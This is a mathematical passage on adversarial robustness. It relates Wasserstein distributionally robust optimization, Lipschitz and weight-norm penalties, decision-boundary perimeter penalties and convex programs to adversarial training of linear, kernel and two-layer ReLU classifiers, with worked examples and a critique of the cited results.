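Write $\ell$ for the loss at fixed parameters and $\mathrm{Lip}(\ell)$ for its Lipschitz constant as a function of the input. Mass that travels a distance $d$ can gain at most $d\cdot\mathrm{Lip}(\ell)$ in loss. The average distance is at most $\varepsilon$, and therefore

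$$\sup_{Q:\,W_1(Q,P_n)\le\varepsilon}\mathbb E_Q[\ell]\;\le\;\mathbb E_{P_n}[\ell]+\varepsilon\,\mathrm{Lip}(\ell).$$

This proof uses neither linearity nor convexity, so the bound holds for any neural network whose loss has a finite Lipschitz constant.

For equality, the adversary must be able to raise the loss at the full rate of $\mathrm{Lip}(\ell)$ per unit of distance. Chu, Lin and Toh (2024), in *Wasserstein distributionally robust optimization and its tractable regularization formulations*, show that it is enough for every training point to have a destination, at some distance $D\ge\varepsilon$, where the loss is higher by $D\cdot\mathrm{Lip}(\ell)$ or arbitrarily close to that. If the adversary moves a fraction $\varepsilon/D$ of each point's mass to its destination, the average distance moved is $\varepsilon$ and the average loss rises by $\varepsilon\,\mathrm{Lip}(\ell)$.

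A convex loss with a finite Lipschitz constant always meets this condition if the inputs are unbounded. The slope of a convex function never decreases along a straight line, so from any starting point the adversary can make the loss grow at close to its steepest rate by moving the input far enough. The squared error has no finite Lipschitz constant, and an order-1 adversary can make it arbitrarily large.

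For linear classifiers with hinge or logistic loss, the Lipschitz constant is $\|w\|_*$. The worst-case loss is therefore the average loss plus $\varepsilon\|w\|_*$, an ordinary norm penalty outside the loss. Gao, Chen and Kleywegt (2017), in *Distributional Robustness and Regularization in Statistical Learning*, prove this without requiring the loss to be convex, as long as it reaches its steepest slope far from the origin. Their printed condition requires this slope in both directions, which rules out their own examples of the hinge loss and the absolute error, but one direction is enough. For regression with absolute errors, they also let the adversary change the labels. The penalty is then $\varepsilon\max(\|w\|_*,1)$, so reducing $\|w\|_*$ below 1 does not lower the penalty further.

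Unlike the shared-budget theorem, this identity does not need inseparable data. In the earlier example with weights $(30,-40)$, moving whole points with a total budget of 0.1 could raise the total hinge loss only from 0 to 6, while the penalty was 7. An adversary that can split points can get closer to 7. Moving a tenth of the point with margin 2 by a distance of 1 gives a loss of 6.9, and moving a hundredth of it by 10 gives 6.99. The loss approaches 7 without reaching it. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, 2024), a survey of the field, describes the general pattern, in which the worst case can involve sending ever smaller amounts of mass ever further away.

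### Where equality fails

Such moves are impossible with images, because pixel values are bounded. Suppose inputs must lie between 0 and 1, the loss is $\ell(x)=x$, and all the data are at $x=1$. The loss is convex, but the adversary cannot raise it above 1, whereas the penalized value is $1+\varepsilon$.

Equality can also fail on an unbounded domain if the loss is bounded above. Suppose $\ell(x)=\min(|x|,1)$, all the data is at $x=5$, and the radius is 0.2. The Lipschitz constant is 1, so the penalized value is 1.2. The worst-case loss is 1, because the loss at $x=5$ is already at its maximum. The loss varies only between $-1$ and $1$, and moving mass there lowers it.

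Chu and colleagues tighten the bound by measuring the Lipschitz constant only from the training points. Their constant is the largest ratio of loss change to distance between a training point and any other input. In this example, the loss drops by 1 over a distance of 5, so the constant falls to 0.2 and the bound becomes 1.04. The bound is still too high because the definition counts a fall in the loss as if it were a rise.

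The identity can also hold for some radii and fail for others. If all the data are at $x=0$ instead, the loss increases at its maximum rate until it reaches 1, so the identity is exact for every $\varepsilon$ up to 1 and fails for larger $\varepsilon$.

### Kernel machines and neural networks

For a kernel machine or neural network, a loss that is convex in the model's output is usually not convex in the input. *Generalised Lipschitz Regularisation Equals Distributional Robustness* (Cranko, Shi and colleagues, 2020) covers such models, but the equality in its title applies only to losses that are convex in the input. For other losses, the paper proves the upper bound above and limits how far that bound can be from the worst case.

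Their limit uses the convex envelope $\bar\ell$, the largest convex function that never exceeds $\ell$. The identity holds exactly for $\bar\ell$, and the worst case for $\ell$ is at least as high as the worst case for $\bar\ell$. The gap between the penalized value and the true worst case is therefore at most

$$\varepsilon\,\mathrm{Lip}(\ell)-\max\big\{0,\;\varepsilon\,\mathrm{Lip}(\bar\ell)-\mathbb E_{P_n}[\ell-\bar\ell]\big\}.$$

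For $\min(|x|,1)$ the envelope is zero everywhere, so the formula allows a gap of 0.2, which is the entire penalty. The same happens with any loss that is bounded above on an unbounded domain, because a convex function that is bounded above there must be constant. The formula then guarantees only that the worst-case loss is at least the clean loss.

Cranko and colleagues describe this limit as tight for a large family of losses, but it can be far larger than the actual gap. One example is the nonconvex loss $\ell(x)=\max(|x|,1-|x|)$ with all the data at 0 and a radius of 0.2. The formula again allows a gap of 0.2, but the actual gap is zero, because moving a little mass very far away brings the average loss as close to 1.2 as one likes. A nonlinear model can therefore satisfy the identity exactly even when the formula allows a gap.

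Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues had already proved the equality for linear models with convex losses, and Gao and colleagues extended that result. For kernel machines, according to Cranko and colleagues, the first group bounded the Lipschitz constant by the function norm times a number that depends on the kernel. A penalty based on the function norm therefore bounds the Lipschitz penalty, which is itself only a bound on the worst case. The earlier function $e^{-x^2}$ has norm 1, which gives a bound of 1.41 on its Lipschitz constant, but its steepest slope is 0.86.

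The survey by Kuhn and colleagues makes the same distinction. It states that the worst-case loss equals the Lipschitz-penalized loss for convex losses at order 1. For Wasserstein adversaries more generally, it calls the worst-case and penalized losses "closely related".

### Why this is not adversarial training

Adversarial training, with its separate radius for each point, is the robust problem for order $\infty$. Gao and colleagues state the correspondence explicitly: the order-$\infty$ worst case is the average of the separate maxima around the training points. If no point moves further than $\varepsilon$, the average distance is at most $\varepsilon$ too, so

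$$\text{adversarial training loss}\;\le\;\text{order-1 worst case}\;\le\;\text{average loss}+\varepsilon\,\mathrm{Lip}(\ell).$$

The first inequality can be strict even when the second is an equality. In the first worked example, with $w=(3,-4)$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the total hinge loss was 2.7 under a separate attack on each point and 3.4 with the norm penalty. An order-1 adversary reaches 3.4 by leaving the point with margin 2 alone, where a small move adds no loss, and using that point's share of the budget on the other two.

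The difference is starker for points in a flat region. Chu and colleagues analyse a loss that is 0 up to $x=-1$, rises linearly to 1 at $x=1$, and stays at 1 beyond that. Suppose all the data are at $x=-3$ and the radius is 0.2.

| Order | Most harmful attack | Worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Move 5% of the mass by 4 | 0.05 |
| 2 | Move 0.25% of the mass by 4 | 0.0025 |
| $\infty$ | None has any effect | 0 |

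The Lipschitz constant is 0.5, so the penalized value is 0.1. Under the adversarial training objective, this model is perfectly robust at that radius, but the Lipschitz penalty would still push the parameters to flatten a slope that no permitted attack can reach.

Cranko and colleagues generalize adversarial training by letting the radius vary from point to point, as long as it averages at most $\varepsilon$. They prove that this adversary is as strong as the order-1 adversary if the loss is continuous and the data distribution has no mass concentrated at single points. They add that the result also holds for finite training sets, but the example with weights $(30,-40)$ is a counterexample, because the order-1 adversary does more damage there by splitting a point than by moving it whole.

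In a simulation with 100 random Gaussian kernel classifiers centred on images of handwritten digits, the adversarial loss found by PGD was close to the Lipschitz-penalized loss for every classifier. But these classifiers had random coefficients and a wide kernel, which makes them smooth. A trained network may be much steeper in some places than around its training data, so the result is weak evidence of how close the two objectives would be for such a network.

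### Higher orders and gradient norms

At order 2, linear regression with squared error has an exact formula for every radius. It follows from a theorem of Chu and colleagues:

$$\sup_{Q:\,W_2(Q,P_n)\le\varepsilon}\text{mean squared error}=\big(\text{root-mean-square error}+\varepsilon\|w\|_*\big)^2.$$

Minimizing this is the same as minimizing the root-mean-square error plus a norm penalty. The worst-case adversary moves each point in proportion to its residual. If the residuals are 0 and 5 and $\varepsilon\|w\|_*=0.7$, the adversary leaves the first point alone and raises the second residual to 5.99, for a mean squared error of 17.9. Standard adversarial training would raise both residuals by 0.7, for a mean squared error of 16.5.

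For nonlinear models, Gao and colleagues prove an approximation. If the loss is differentiable and its gradient does not change too abruptly, then for orders above 1 and small $\varepsilon$ the worst-case loss is roughly

$$\mathbb E_{P_n}[\ell]+\varepsilon\Big(\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\|\nabla_x\ell(x_i,y_i)\|_*^{\,q}\Big)^{1/q},\qquad \frac1p+\frac1q=1.$$

The error shrinks faster than $\varepsilon$. If the gradient is Lipschitz, the error is $O(\varepsilon^2)$ for orders 2 and up. For order 2, the penalty is the root mean square of the gradient norms. For order $\infty$, it is their average, which is the gradient penalty for per-point attacks.

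At order 1, the formula becomes the largest gradient norm at any training point, and for a fixed training set it can be wrong however small the radius is. In the flat-region example, the gradient at the data is zero, so the formula gives zero, but the order-1 worst case is $\varepsilon/4$ for every radius $\varepsilon$ up to 4. At order 2, the worst case is $\varepsilon^2/16$, which becomes negligible relative to $\varepsilon$ as the radius shrinks.

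Gao and colleagues' result for order 1 therefore relies on the training set growing as the radius shrinks. With enough data, some training point falls where the loss is close to its steepest, and the largest gradient norm approaches the Lipschitz constant, provided the data distribution covers those steep regions. Photographs fill only a small part of the space of possible pixel values, so the loss may well be steepest where no photograph would lie.

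### Computing the Lipschitz constant

Scaman and Virmaux proved that computing the Lipschitz constant of a neural network is NP-hard, as Cranko and colleagues note, so no efficient method is likely to work for every network. A common substitute is the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants, which is an upper bound.

This product can be a very loose bound. For example, a network with one input and two hidden units can compute $\max(0,x)$ and $\max(0,-x)$ in those units and output the first minus the second. The output is $x$, so the Lipschitz constant is 1. But both weight matrices have norm $\sqrt2$, so the product of the norms is 2. The product doesn't account for the two units never being active at the same time. Ten copies of this network in a row still output $x$, but the bound is $2^{10}=1024$, so a penalty on the product would be large even though the Lipschitz constant is still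 1.

For Gaussian kernel machines, Cranko and colleagues approximate an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant from randomly sampled points. This bound was much closer to the true constant than the one from the function norm, and the number of samples needed barely grows with the input dimension. In their experiments they used a faster variant, which repeatedly looks for the input where the current model is steepest and limits the gradient there, so this penalty too requires a search over inputs.

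Under PGD attacks on MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10, the resulting models were more accurate than Parseval networks, which limit the Lipschitz constant by keeping their weight matrices close to orthogonal. On CIFAR-10, the attacks changed features extracted by a trained network rather than pixels. The experiments compared two ways of controlling the Lipschitz constant but included no adversarially trained model, so they do not test whether a Lipschitz penalty can replace adversarial training.

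## Arbitrary classifiers: robustness as a penalty on the decision boundary

Weight norms, function norms and Lipschitz constants all limit how fast a model's output can change, but a classifier's error rate depends only on which side of the decision boundary each input falls on. The 0–1 loss, which is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, jumps at that boundary, so its Lipschitz constant is infinite and the Lipschitz bound is useless. Still, for every classifier, linear or not, the robust error rate exactly equals the ordinary error rate plus a penalty that measures how much correctly classified data lies close to the boundary.

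### The identity

With two classes, labelled 0 and 1, a classifier is the set $A$ of inputs it labels 1. Its clean risk is the probability that it mislabels a random example. Its robust risk is the probability that it mislabels some input less than $\varepsilon$ away from the example. The adversary here perturbs each point separately, as in adversarial training, and corresponds to an order-$\infty$ Wasserstein ball.

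Misclassified examples count towards both the clean risk and the robust risk, because the adversary can leave them where they are. Correctly classified examples that lie within $\varepsilon$ of an input to which the classifier gives the other label count towards the robust risk only. The rest count towards neither. The robust risk therefore exceeds the clean risk by exactly the probability that an example is correctly classified but within $\varepsilon$ of the decision boundary.

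Bungert, García Trillos and Murray (2022), in *The Geometry of Adversarial Training in Binary Classification*, write this as

$$\text{robust risk}(A)=\text{clean risk}(A)+\varepsilon\,\mathrm{Per}_\varepsilon(A),$$

$$\mathrm{Per}_\varepsilon(A)=\frac1\varepsilon\Big[P\big(y=0,\;x\notin A,\;\mathrm{dist}(x,A)<\varepsilon\big)+P\big(y=1,\;x\in A,\;\mathrm{dist}(x,A^c)<\varepsilon\big)\Big],$$

where $A^c$ is the set of inputs labelled 0. They call $\mathrm{Per}_\varepsilon$ a nonlocal perimeter. In two dimensions, a strip of width $\varepsilon$ along a curve has an area of about $\varepsilon$ times the curve's length, so dividing by $\varepsilon$ leaves a kind of length, weighted by the data in the strip. It is nonlocal because it depends on data up to $\varepsilon$ away from the boundary. The identity holds for any distance and any data distribution, including a finite training set.

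Even for a linear classifier, the penalty on the decision boundary is not a penalty on the weight norm. An attack can cause a correctly classified example to be misclassified if the example's margin is below $\varepsilon\|w\|_*$. Rescaling the weights does not change which attacks succeed, so it leaves the boundary penalty unchanged, whereas a penalty on $\|w\|_*$ would grow with the weights.

### A one-dimensional example

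Suppose class 0 is uniform on $[-1,0]$, class 1 is uniform on $[0,1]$, each makes up half the data, and $\varepsilon=0.1$. Any interval of length 0.1 within $[-1,1]$ then holds 5% of the data. Each of the four classifiers in the table labels inputs to the right of its threshold as class 1, except where noted.

| Classifier | Clean risk | Penalty $\varepsilon\,\mathrm{Per}_\varepsilon$ | Robust risk |
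|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold at 0 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Threshold at 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Threshold at 0, but (0.5, 0.52) labelled 0 | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| Threshold at 0, but the single input 0.5 labelled 0 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

Misclassifying the interval $(0.5,0.52)$ adds only 0.01 to the clean risk but 0.11 to the robust risk, because every point between 0.4 and 0.62 is now misclassified or can be perturbed into the interval. Shrinking the interval to a single point eliminates its effect on the clean risk but barely reduces its effect on the robust risk. The penalty therefore discourages small misclassified regions far more strongly than their size would suggest.

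The first two rows have the same robust risk, as does every threshold between $-0.1$ and $0.1$. Moving the threshold away from 0 misclassifies examples that were previously only vulnerable to attack, so the clean risk rises and the penalty falls by the same amount.

No classifier can have a robust risk below 0.1 in this example. We can pair each class 0 example in $(-0.2,0)$ with a class 1 example just under 0.2 to its right. The adversary can move both to the input halfway between them, and any label the classifier gives that input is wrong for one of the two. The pairs contain 20% of the data, so the classifier gets at least 10% of the data wrong under attack. In general, as Bungert and colleagues explain, solving an optimal transport problem that matches examples of opposite classes within $2\varepsilon$ of each other gives the lowest possible robust risk. For a finite training set, this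 problem is finite, unlike a direct search over all possible sets $A$.

### Submodularity and the convex relaxation

The perimeter is submodular, meaning that for any two sets

$$\mathrm{Per}_\varepsilon(A\cup B)+\mathrm{Per}_\varepsilon(A\cap B)\le\mathrm{Per}_\varepsilon(A)+\mathrm{Per}_\varepsilon(B).$$

The clean risk satisfies the same relation with equality. Therefore, if $A$ and $B$ both minimize the robust risk, their union and intersection do too. So there is a largest and a smallest optimal classifier, up to sets of measure zero. All optimal classifiers agree on inputs inside the smallest set and on those outside the largest. In the example, optimal classifiers can disagree only between $-0.1$ and $0.1$, or more than 0.1 beyond the ends of the data, where labels have no effect.

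Submodularity also leads to a convex version of the problem. Replace the set $A$ with a function $u$ that gives each input a score between 0 and 1. The counterpart of the perimeter is a total variation, which measures how far the adversary can raise the score of class 0 examples and lower that of class 1 examples:

$$\mathrm{TV}_\varepsilon(u)=\frac1\varepsilon\,\mathbb E\Big[\mathbf 1_{y=0}\big(\sup_{\tilde x}u(\tilde x)-u(x)\big)+\mathbf 1_{y=1}\big(u(x)-\inf_{\tilde x}u(\tilde x)\big)\Big],$$

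with $\tilde x$ ranging over inputs within $\varepsilon$ of $x$. The relaxed problem is to minimize $\mathbb E|u(x)-y|+\varepsilon\,\mathrm{TV}_\varepsilon(u)$, which is convex in $u$.

The relaxation is exact because of the coarea formula,

$$\mathrm{TV}_\varepsilon(u)=\int_0^1\mathrm{Per}_\varepsilon(\{u\ge t\})\,dt.$$

The average error $\mathbb E|u(x)-y|$ splits up in the same way, so the relaxed objective is the average, over all cut-offs $t$, of the robust risk of the classifier that assigns label 1 when $u\ge t$. An average cannot be lower than its smallest value, so no soft score can achieve a lower objective than the best set. If $u$ is optimal, almost every cut-off gives an optimal classifier. In the example, a score that rises linearly from 0 at $-0.1$ to 1 at $0.1$ reaches the minimum of 0.1, and every cut-off gives one of the optimal thresholds.

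Bungert and colleagues use the relaxation to prove that an optimal robust classifier exists under mild conditions, which hold for finite training sets and for distributions with densities in Euclidean space. This needs proof because changing the label of a single input can change the robust risk, as the last row of the table shows, so a sequence of ever better classifiers might converge to a worse one.

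For $\ell_2$ attacks, they also show that at least one optimal classifier has a smooth boundary, whose direction changes continuously. Part of the reason is that the robust risk never rises when we remove every part of $A$ that no ball of radius $\varepsilon$ inside $A$ covers. An attack could already change the label of any class 1 example in those parts, so removing them adds no error. The same operation applied to $A^c$ would remove the misclassified interval in the table. Other optimal classifiers may still have irregular boundaries.

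### Small perturbation radii

As $\varepsilon$ shrinks, the strip narrows towards the boundary itself. Bungert and Stinson (2024), in *Gamma-convergence of a nonlocal perimeter arising in adversarial machine learning*, identify the limit. If $\rho_0$ and $\rho_1$ are the densities of the two classes, scaled by how common each class is, and both are continuous, the nonlocal perimeter becomes

$$\int_{\partial A}(\rho_0+\rho_1)\,dS,$$

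the length or area of the boundary, weighted by the density of the data along it. A boundary through a sparsely populated region is cheap even if it is long.

Where both densities jump, the limiting weight can be smaller than the weight computed from the nonlocal perimeter of a fixed classifier. In the one-dimensional example, a threshold at 0 has $\mathrm{Per}_\varepsilon=1$ for every small $\varepsilon$, but the limiting weight is $\tfrac12$. This is because the limit is a Gamma-limit, the lowest limiting value attainable by classifiers that converge to the original one as $\varepsilon$ shrinks, and shifting the threshold by $\varepsilon$ halves the perimeter. Bungert and Stinson describe such a shift as a pre-emptive move that lowers the adversarial training objective. In this example the objective stays the same, because the clean risk rises by as much as the perimeter penalty falls.

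Their main application is to cases where several classifiers share the lowest clean risk. Under a regularity condition, as the adversary's budget goes to zero, the solutions of adversarial training approach one that has the smallest weighted perimeter among these classifiers. With continuous densities, an infinitesimal adversary therefore breaks the tie, much as adversarially trained linear regression selects the smallest-norm weights among those that fit the data perfectly.

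The conclusion can fail when the densities are discontinuous, and it does fail in an example the paper uses to illustrate it. Class 0 has density $3/16$ on $(-2,-1)$ and $2/16$ on $(-1,1)$, while class 1 has density $2/16$ on $(-1,1)$ and $5/16$ on $(1,2)$. Every threshold from $-1$ to $1$ has the lowest clean risk. The limiting perimeter is $3/16$ at $-1$ and $4/16$ at the other thresholds in this range, so minimizing it selects $-1$. But a classifier reaches the lower perimeter only by moving its threshold to $-1-\varepsilon$, where it misclassifies some of class 0. Its robust risk is then $6\varepsilon/16$ above the lowest clean risk, compared with $4\varepsilon/16$ for a threshold at 0, so the threshold at 0 stays optimal however small $\varepsilon$ becomes.

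These results are for $\ell_2$ attacks. *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (2026) extends the limit to other norms, under stronger assumptions on the densities. With another norm, the thickness of the strip is multiplied by the dual norm of the boundary's unit normal. For the boundary with weights $(3,-4)$, this makes the $\ell_\infty$ strip $7/5=1.4$ times as thick as the $\ell_2$ strip, whereas for a boundary perpendicular to a coordinate axis the two are equally thick. The penalty therefore depends on the boundary's orientation, through the same dual norm as in the linear case.

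### Moving boundaries and more classes

Related work studies how the optimal boundary moves as the adversary gets stronger. According to *Adversarial Classification* (2020), for $\varepsilon$ near zero the boundary moves towards regions with less data and becomes shorter. This resembles mean curvature flow, though the paper notes that the match is not exact. In mean curvature flow, each point of a surface moves at a speed equal to the curvature there, so bumps flatten and small spheres shrink to nothing.

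Bungert, Laux and Stinson (2024) prove in *A mean curvature flow arising in adversarial training* that, as $\varepsilon$ goes to zero, the decision boundary in a modified training scheme follows a weighted version of this flow until the first singularity, for example when a region disappears. The scheme starts from a classifier with the lowest clean risk. Each step then chooses a new classifier that minimizes the nonlocal perimeter plus a penalty for every input whose label changes, and the penalty grows with the input's distance from the previous boundary. Without the distance term, the scheme would stay at its starting point for small $\varepsilon$. Ordinary adversarial training has no such term, so the theorem gives only indirect support to their suggestion that adversarial training works by locally shortening the decision boundary.

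The sorting argument behind the identity works for any number of classes, so the robust risk is still the clean risk plus the probability that an example is classified correctly but lies within $\varepsilon$ of an input that the classifier labels differently. The rest of the theory is harder to extend, because a single set no longer describes the classifier, and unions and intersections lose their simple meaning. García Trillos and co-authors have extended some of the existence results and, according to Bungert and Stinson, have recast the multiclass problem as optimal transport among several distributions at once.

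### What carries over to neural networks

The identity applies to the decision set of a network with any parameters. For the 0–1 loss, robust and penalized training therefore have equal objectives at every parameter value, which is the strictest standard of equivalence. But the penalty is not explicit, because checking whether an example lies within $\varepsilon$ of the boundary requires the same search that adversarial training performs.

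The convexity and existence results also assume that the classifier can be any measurable set, or any measurable score function. The decision sets of a fixed architecture are usually not closed under unions and intersections. For instance, a linear classifier in the plane labels a half-plane, and the intersection of two half-planes is generally a wedge, which no linear classifier can produce. The relaxed objective is convex in the function $u$, but it is generally not convex in the weights of a network that computes $u$.

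Training also uses a different loss, since the 0–1 loss has zero gradient almost everywhere. Rescaling a network's output leaves the perimeter unchanged but, as in the linear case, changes how much an attack adds to the logistic loss. Bungert and colleagues also define the penalty for general losses as the robust loss minus the clean loss, but they find it harder to interpret, so they restrict their analysis to the 0–1 loss. With cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, the problem over sets and its relaxation may no longer have the same minimum. Later work cited in *Duality for the Adversarial Total Variation* (2026) studies the existence of solutions for general losses.

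The penalty also depends on the data and on $\varepsilon$, whereas a weight norm depends only on the model. If the labels in the one-dimensional example are swapped while the threshold stays at 0, the nonlocal perimeter drops from 1 to 0, because no correctly classified examples remain for the adversary to attack. A larger radius $\varepsilon$ changes the penalty itself and not only its coefficient. On a finite training set, only the training examples contribute to the perimeter, so a boundary at least $\varepsilon$ away from all of them incurs no penalty, however irregular it is.

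## Two-layer networks: where weight norms stop measuring robustness

A two-layer network computes several weighted sums of the input, passes each through a simple nonlinear function and adds the results using a second set of weights. The norms of these weights can be computed without a search, unlike the boundary penalty, and they limit how far an attack can move the output. But the limit is often loose, and on some data the networks with small weights are much less robust than others that fit equally well.

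### From one unit to many

The usual nonlinear function is the ReLU, $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)=\max(0,z)$. A single unit outputs $\mathrm{ReLU}(w\cdot x+b)$, and $w\cdot x+b$ is its pre-activation. An attack can raise the pre-activation by at most $\varepsilon\|w\|_*$. The ReLU never falls as its input rises, so

$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\mathrm{ReLU}\big(w\cdot(x+\delta)+b\big)=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(w\cdot x+b+\varepsilon\|w\|_*\big).$$

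This is exact, and it gives the largest output of a one-unit network with a positive output weight. With $w=(3,-4)$ and an $\ell_\infty$ radius of 0.1, the worst-case perturbation raises the pre-activation by 0.7. The unit's output goes from 1 to 1.7 if the pre-activation was 1, from 0 to 0.2 if it was $-0.5$, and stays at 0 if it was $-1$. The norm is inside the ReLU here, much as it was inside the loss for linear classifiers.

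A network with many units computes $f(x)=\sum_j v_j\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w_j\cdot x+b_j)$. Adding up the largest change in each unit gives

$$|f(x+\delta)-f(x)|\le\varepsilon\sum_j|v_j|\,\|w_j\|_*.$$

This unitwise bound assumes that a single perturbation can be the worst for every unit at once, which is often false. For example, in $|x|=\mathrm{ReLU}(x)+\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$ at $x=0$ with $\varepsilon=0.1$, the first unit rises most if $\delta=0.1$ and the second if $\delta=-0.1$. Either choice raises the output by 0.1, but the bound is 0.2.

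The bound can also be positive when no attack has any effect. The network $\mathrm{ReLU}(10x)-\mathrm{ReLU}(10x)$ outputs zero everywhere, yet its bound at $\varepsilon=0.1$ is 2. With weights of 1000 instead of 10, the bound is 200.

A weight penalty would shrink these two units to zero, because doing so changes no prediction. The example therefore shows that the two objectives differ at some parameter values, but they could still have the same minimizers. It also leaves open whether training with a weight penalty produces a robust network, which is worth asking because weight decay penalizes the unitwise bound. Weight decay adds $\frac\beta2\sum_j(\|w_j\|_2^2+v_j^2)$ to the loss. For a unit without a bias, multiplying $w_j$ by a positive constant and dividing $v_j$ by the same constant leaves the output unchanged. At the scaling that minimizes the penalty, it equals $\beta\sum_j|v_j|\,\|w_j\|_2$,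 which is the bound for $\ell_2$ attacks with $\beta$ in place of $\varepsilon$.

### Convex programs for robust training

Pilanci and Ergen proved in 2020 that training a sufficiently wide two-layer ReLU network with weight decay and a convex loss has the same optimal value as a convex program. The program has separate weight vectors for each possible activation pattern (the set of training inputs for which a unit is on), and those vectors must produce that pattern.

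Bai, Gautam and Sojoudi (2022), in *Efficient Global Optimization of Two-layer ReLU Networks*, extended the program to adversarial training. For the hinge loss and $\ell_\infty$ attacks, it minimizes

$$\frac1n\sum_k\max\big(0,\;1-y_k\,\theta_k\cdot x_k+\varepsilon\|\theta_k\|_1\big)+\beta\sum_i\big(\|u_i\|_2+\|u_i'\|_2\big).$$

The vector $u_i$ belongs to a unit with pattern $i$ and a positive output weight, and $u_i'$ to one with a negative output weight. The vector $\theta_k$ is the sum of the $u_i$ minus the sum of the $u_i'$, taken over the patterns that are on at example $k$. The loss is the exact formula for a linear classifier, with $\theta_k$ in place of $w$. It uses the norm of this combined vector rather than the sum of the individual norms, so units that cancel do not reduce the margin.

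The linear formula is valid only if no unit switches on or off within the attack's reach. The program therefore requires, for every pattern and every example,

$$(2d_{ik}-1)\,u_i\cdot x_k\ge\varepsilon\|u_i\|_1,$$

where $d_{ik}$ is 1 if pattern $i$ is on at example $k$ and 0 if it is off. The same condition applies to $u_i'$. It keeps every unit's switching point at least $\varepsilon$ away from every training example. This excludes many networks, such as $|x|$ when there is a training example at 0. Because the program searches a restricted set, its optimal value is only an upper bound on that of adversarial training with weight decay. The restriction is severe for dense data. In one dimension, no unit can switch anywhere between two neighbouring examples that are less than $2\varepsilon$ apart.

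The number of patterns grows exponentially with the rank of the data matrix, so Bai and colleagues sample patterns at random. In a test of ordinary training on 40 points in the plane, the theoretical limit was 11,239 patterns, but sampling more than 128 barely improved the loss.

On 600 CIFAR-10 images of birds and ships, reduced to 147 numbers each, the robust program with 36 sampled patterns produced more accurate networks than ordinary adversarial training with the fast gradient sign method or PGD, both with and without an attack. It also reached a lower training objective, even though it minimizes only an upper bound, so ordinary adversarial training must have failed to find the best network. In the kernel experiments on shellfish data, optimizing a bound also worked better than optimizing the exact objective, which was harder to do. However, the problem was tiny, so the result is weak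 evidence about larger networks.

In *Adversarial Training of Polynomial and ReLU Activation Networks via Convex Optimization*, Kuelbs, Lall and Pilanci (2024) avoid activation patterns by replacing the ReLU with a rough quadratic approximation, $0.09z^2+0.5z+0.47$. The network's output is then a quadratic function of the input, however many units it has, and its worst case over an $\ell_2$ ball can be certified exactly.

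Take $f(x)=x^2$ at $x=1$ with $\varepsilon=0.1$. To prove that no attack raises $f$ above 1.21, it is enough to note that

$$1.21-(1+\Delta)^2-11\,(0.01-\Delta^2)=10\,(\Delta-0.1)^2\ge0.$$

For any allowed $\Delta$ the term $0.01-\Delta^2$ is non-negative, so $(1+\Delta)^2$ cannot exceed 1.21. The attack $\Delta=0.1$ reaches this value, so the certificate is tight. The S-procedure, a classical result, guarantees that some multiplier (here 11) gives a tight certificate for any quadratic over a ball. Checking the certificate means checking that a matrix has no negative eigenvalues, and the matrix depends linearly on the coefficients of the network's quadratic. The whole training problem becomes a semidefinite program, which is convex.

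Kuelbs and colleagues prove that this program has the same optimal value as the original non-convex adversarial training problem. The theorem requires first-layer weight vectors of length 1, an $\ell_1$ penalty on the output weights, a convex loss that never increases with the margin, and enough units (at most $2(d+1)$ are needed for $d$ input features). The program replaces the inner maximization exactly, using a separate multiplier and matrix condition for each training example rather than a norm penalty, so how much robustness adds to the objective still depends on where the data lie.

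On a breast cancer dataset, networks trained with and without the robust program both had 99.3% clean accuracy. Under $\ell_\infty$ attacks of size 0.9, the robustly trained network kept 76.4% accuracy and the other kept 15.0%. On Ionosphere, a dataset of radar signals, robust training lowered clean accuracy from 83.1% to 80.3% and raised accuracy at attack size 0.25 from 52.1% to 64.8%. These attacks took only one gradient step, so stronger ones might do more damage.

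Kuelbs and colleagues also replaced the last two layers of an image classifier pre-trained on CIFAR-10 and trained only the new layers. With a quadratic network trained on 1% of the images, accuracy under attack at $\varepsilon=8/255$ was 30.8%, compared with 17.0% for the original classifier. A ReLU version, trained on all the images with a penalty that only approximately enforced the constraints of Bai and colleagues, reached 40.1%. Robust training of the last layers protects against changes to the features they receive, so neither program guarantees robustness to changes in the pixels. The original classifier's 17.0% is suspicious because undefended CIFAR-10 networks usually fall to almost zero under PGD at this radius, so the attack may have been weak.

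### Minimum-norm networks that are not robust

For linear classifiers, small weights and robustness go together. If every training example has a margin $y_i\,w\cdot x_i$ of at least 1, its $\ell_2$ distance from the decision boundary is at least $1/\|w\|_2$. The smallest weights that achieve these margins therefore give the classifier whose closest training example is as far from the boundary as possible. The corresponding problem for a network with parameters $\theta$ is

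$$\min_\theta\tfrac12\|\theta\|_2^2\quad\text{such that}\quad y_i f(x_i)\ge1\text{ for all }i.$$

With weight decay, the direction of $\theta$ approaches that of a solution to this problem as the decay coefficient goes to zero, if training finds the global minimum. Lyu and Li, and Ji and Telgarsky, studied training without a penalty under gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. They proved that once the logistic or exponential loss is low enough, the direction of $\theta$ converges to that of a stationary point of the same problem. A stationary point satisfies the first-order conditions for a minimum but may not be one. This tendency of unpenalized training towards particular solutions is called implicit bias.

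Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022) proved in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* that for two-layer ReLU networks, every such stationary point can be fragile even though a robust network exists. They assume $m$ nearly orthogonal training inputs of length $\sqrt d$ in $d$ dimensions, with $m$ at most $(d+1)/(3(p+1))$, where $p$ is the largest absolute inner product between two different inputs. Some network then classifies every example correctly and withstands any $\ell_2$ perturbation up to a constant times $\sqrt d$. But at every stationary point, a perturbation of order $\sqrt{d/m}$ changes the predicted label of every training example, provided each label makes up a fixed share of the data. For random inputs, $m$ can be about $\sqrt d$, which makes the perturbation about $d^{1/4}$, ignoring logarithmic factors.

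A version of their introductory example with $d=100$ shows how this can happen. Input $i$ has the value 10 in coordinate $i$ and 0 elsewhere. The first 50 inputs have label $+1$ and the other 50 have label $-1$. Write $t_j$ for coordinate $j$. Three networks output exactly $+1$ or $-1$, as required, on every training input:

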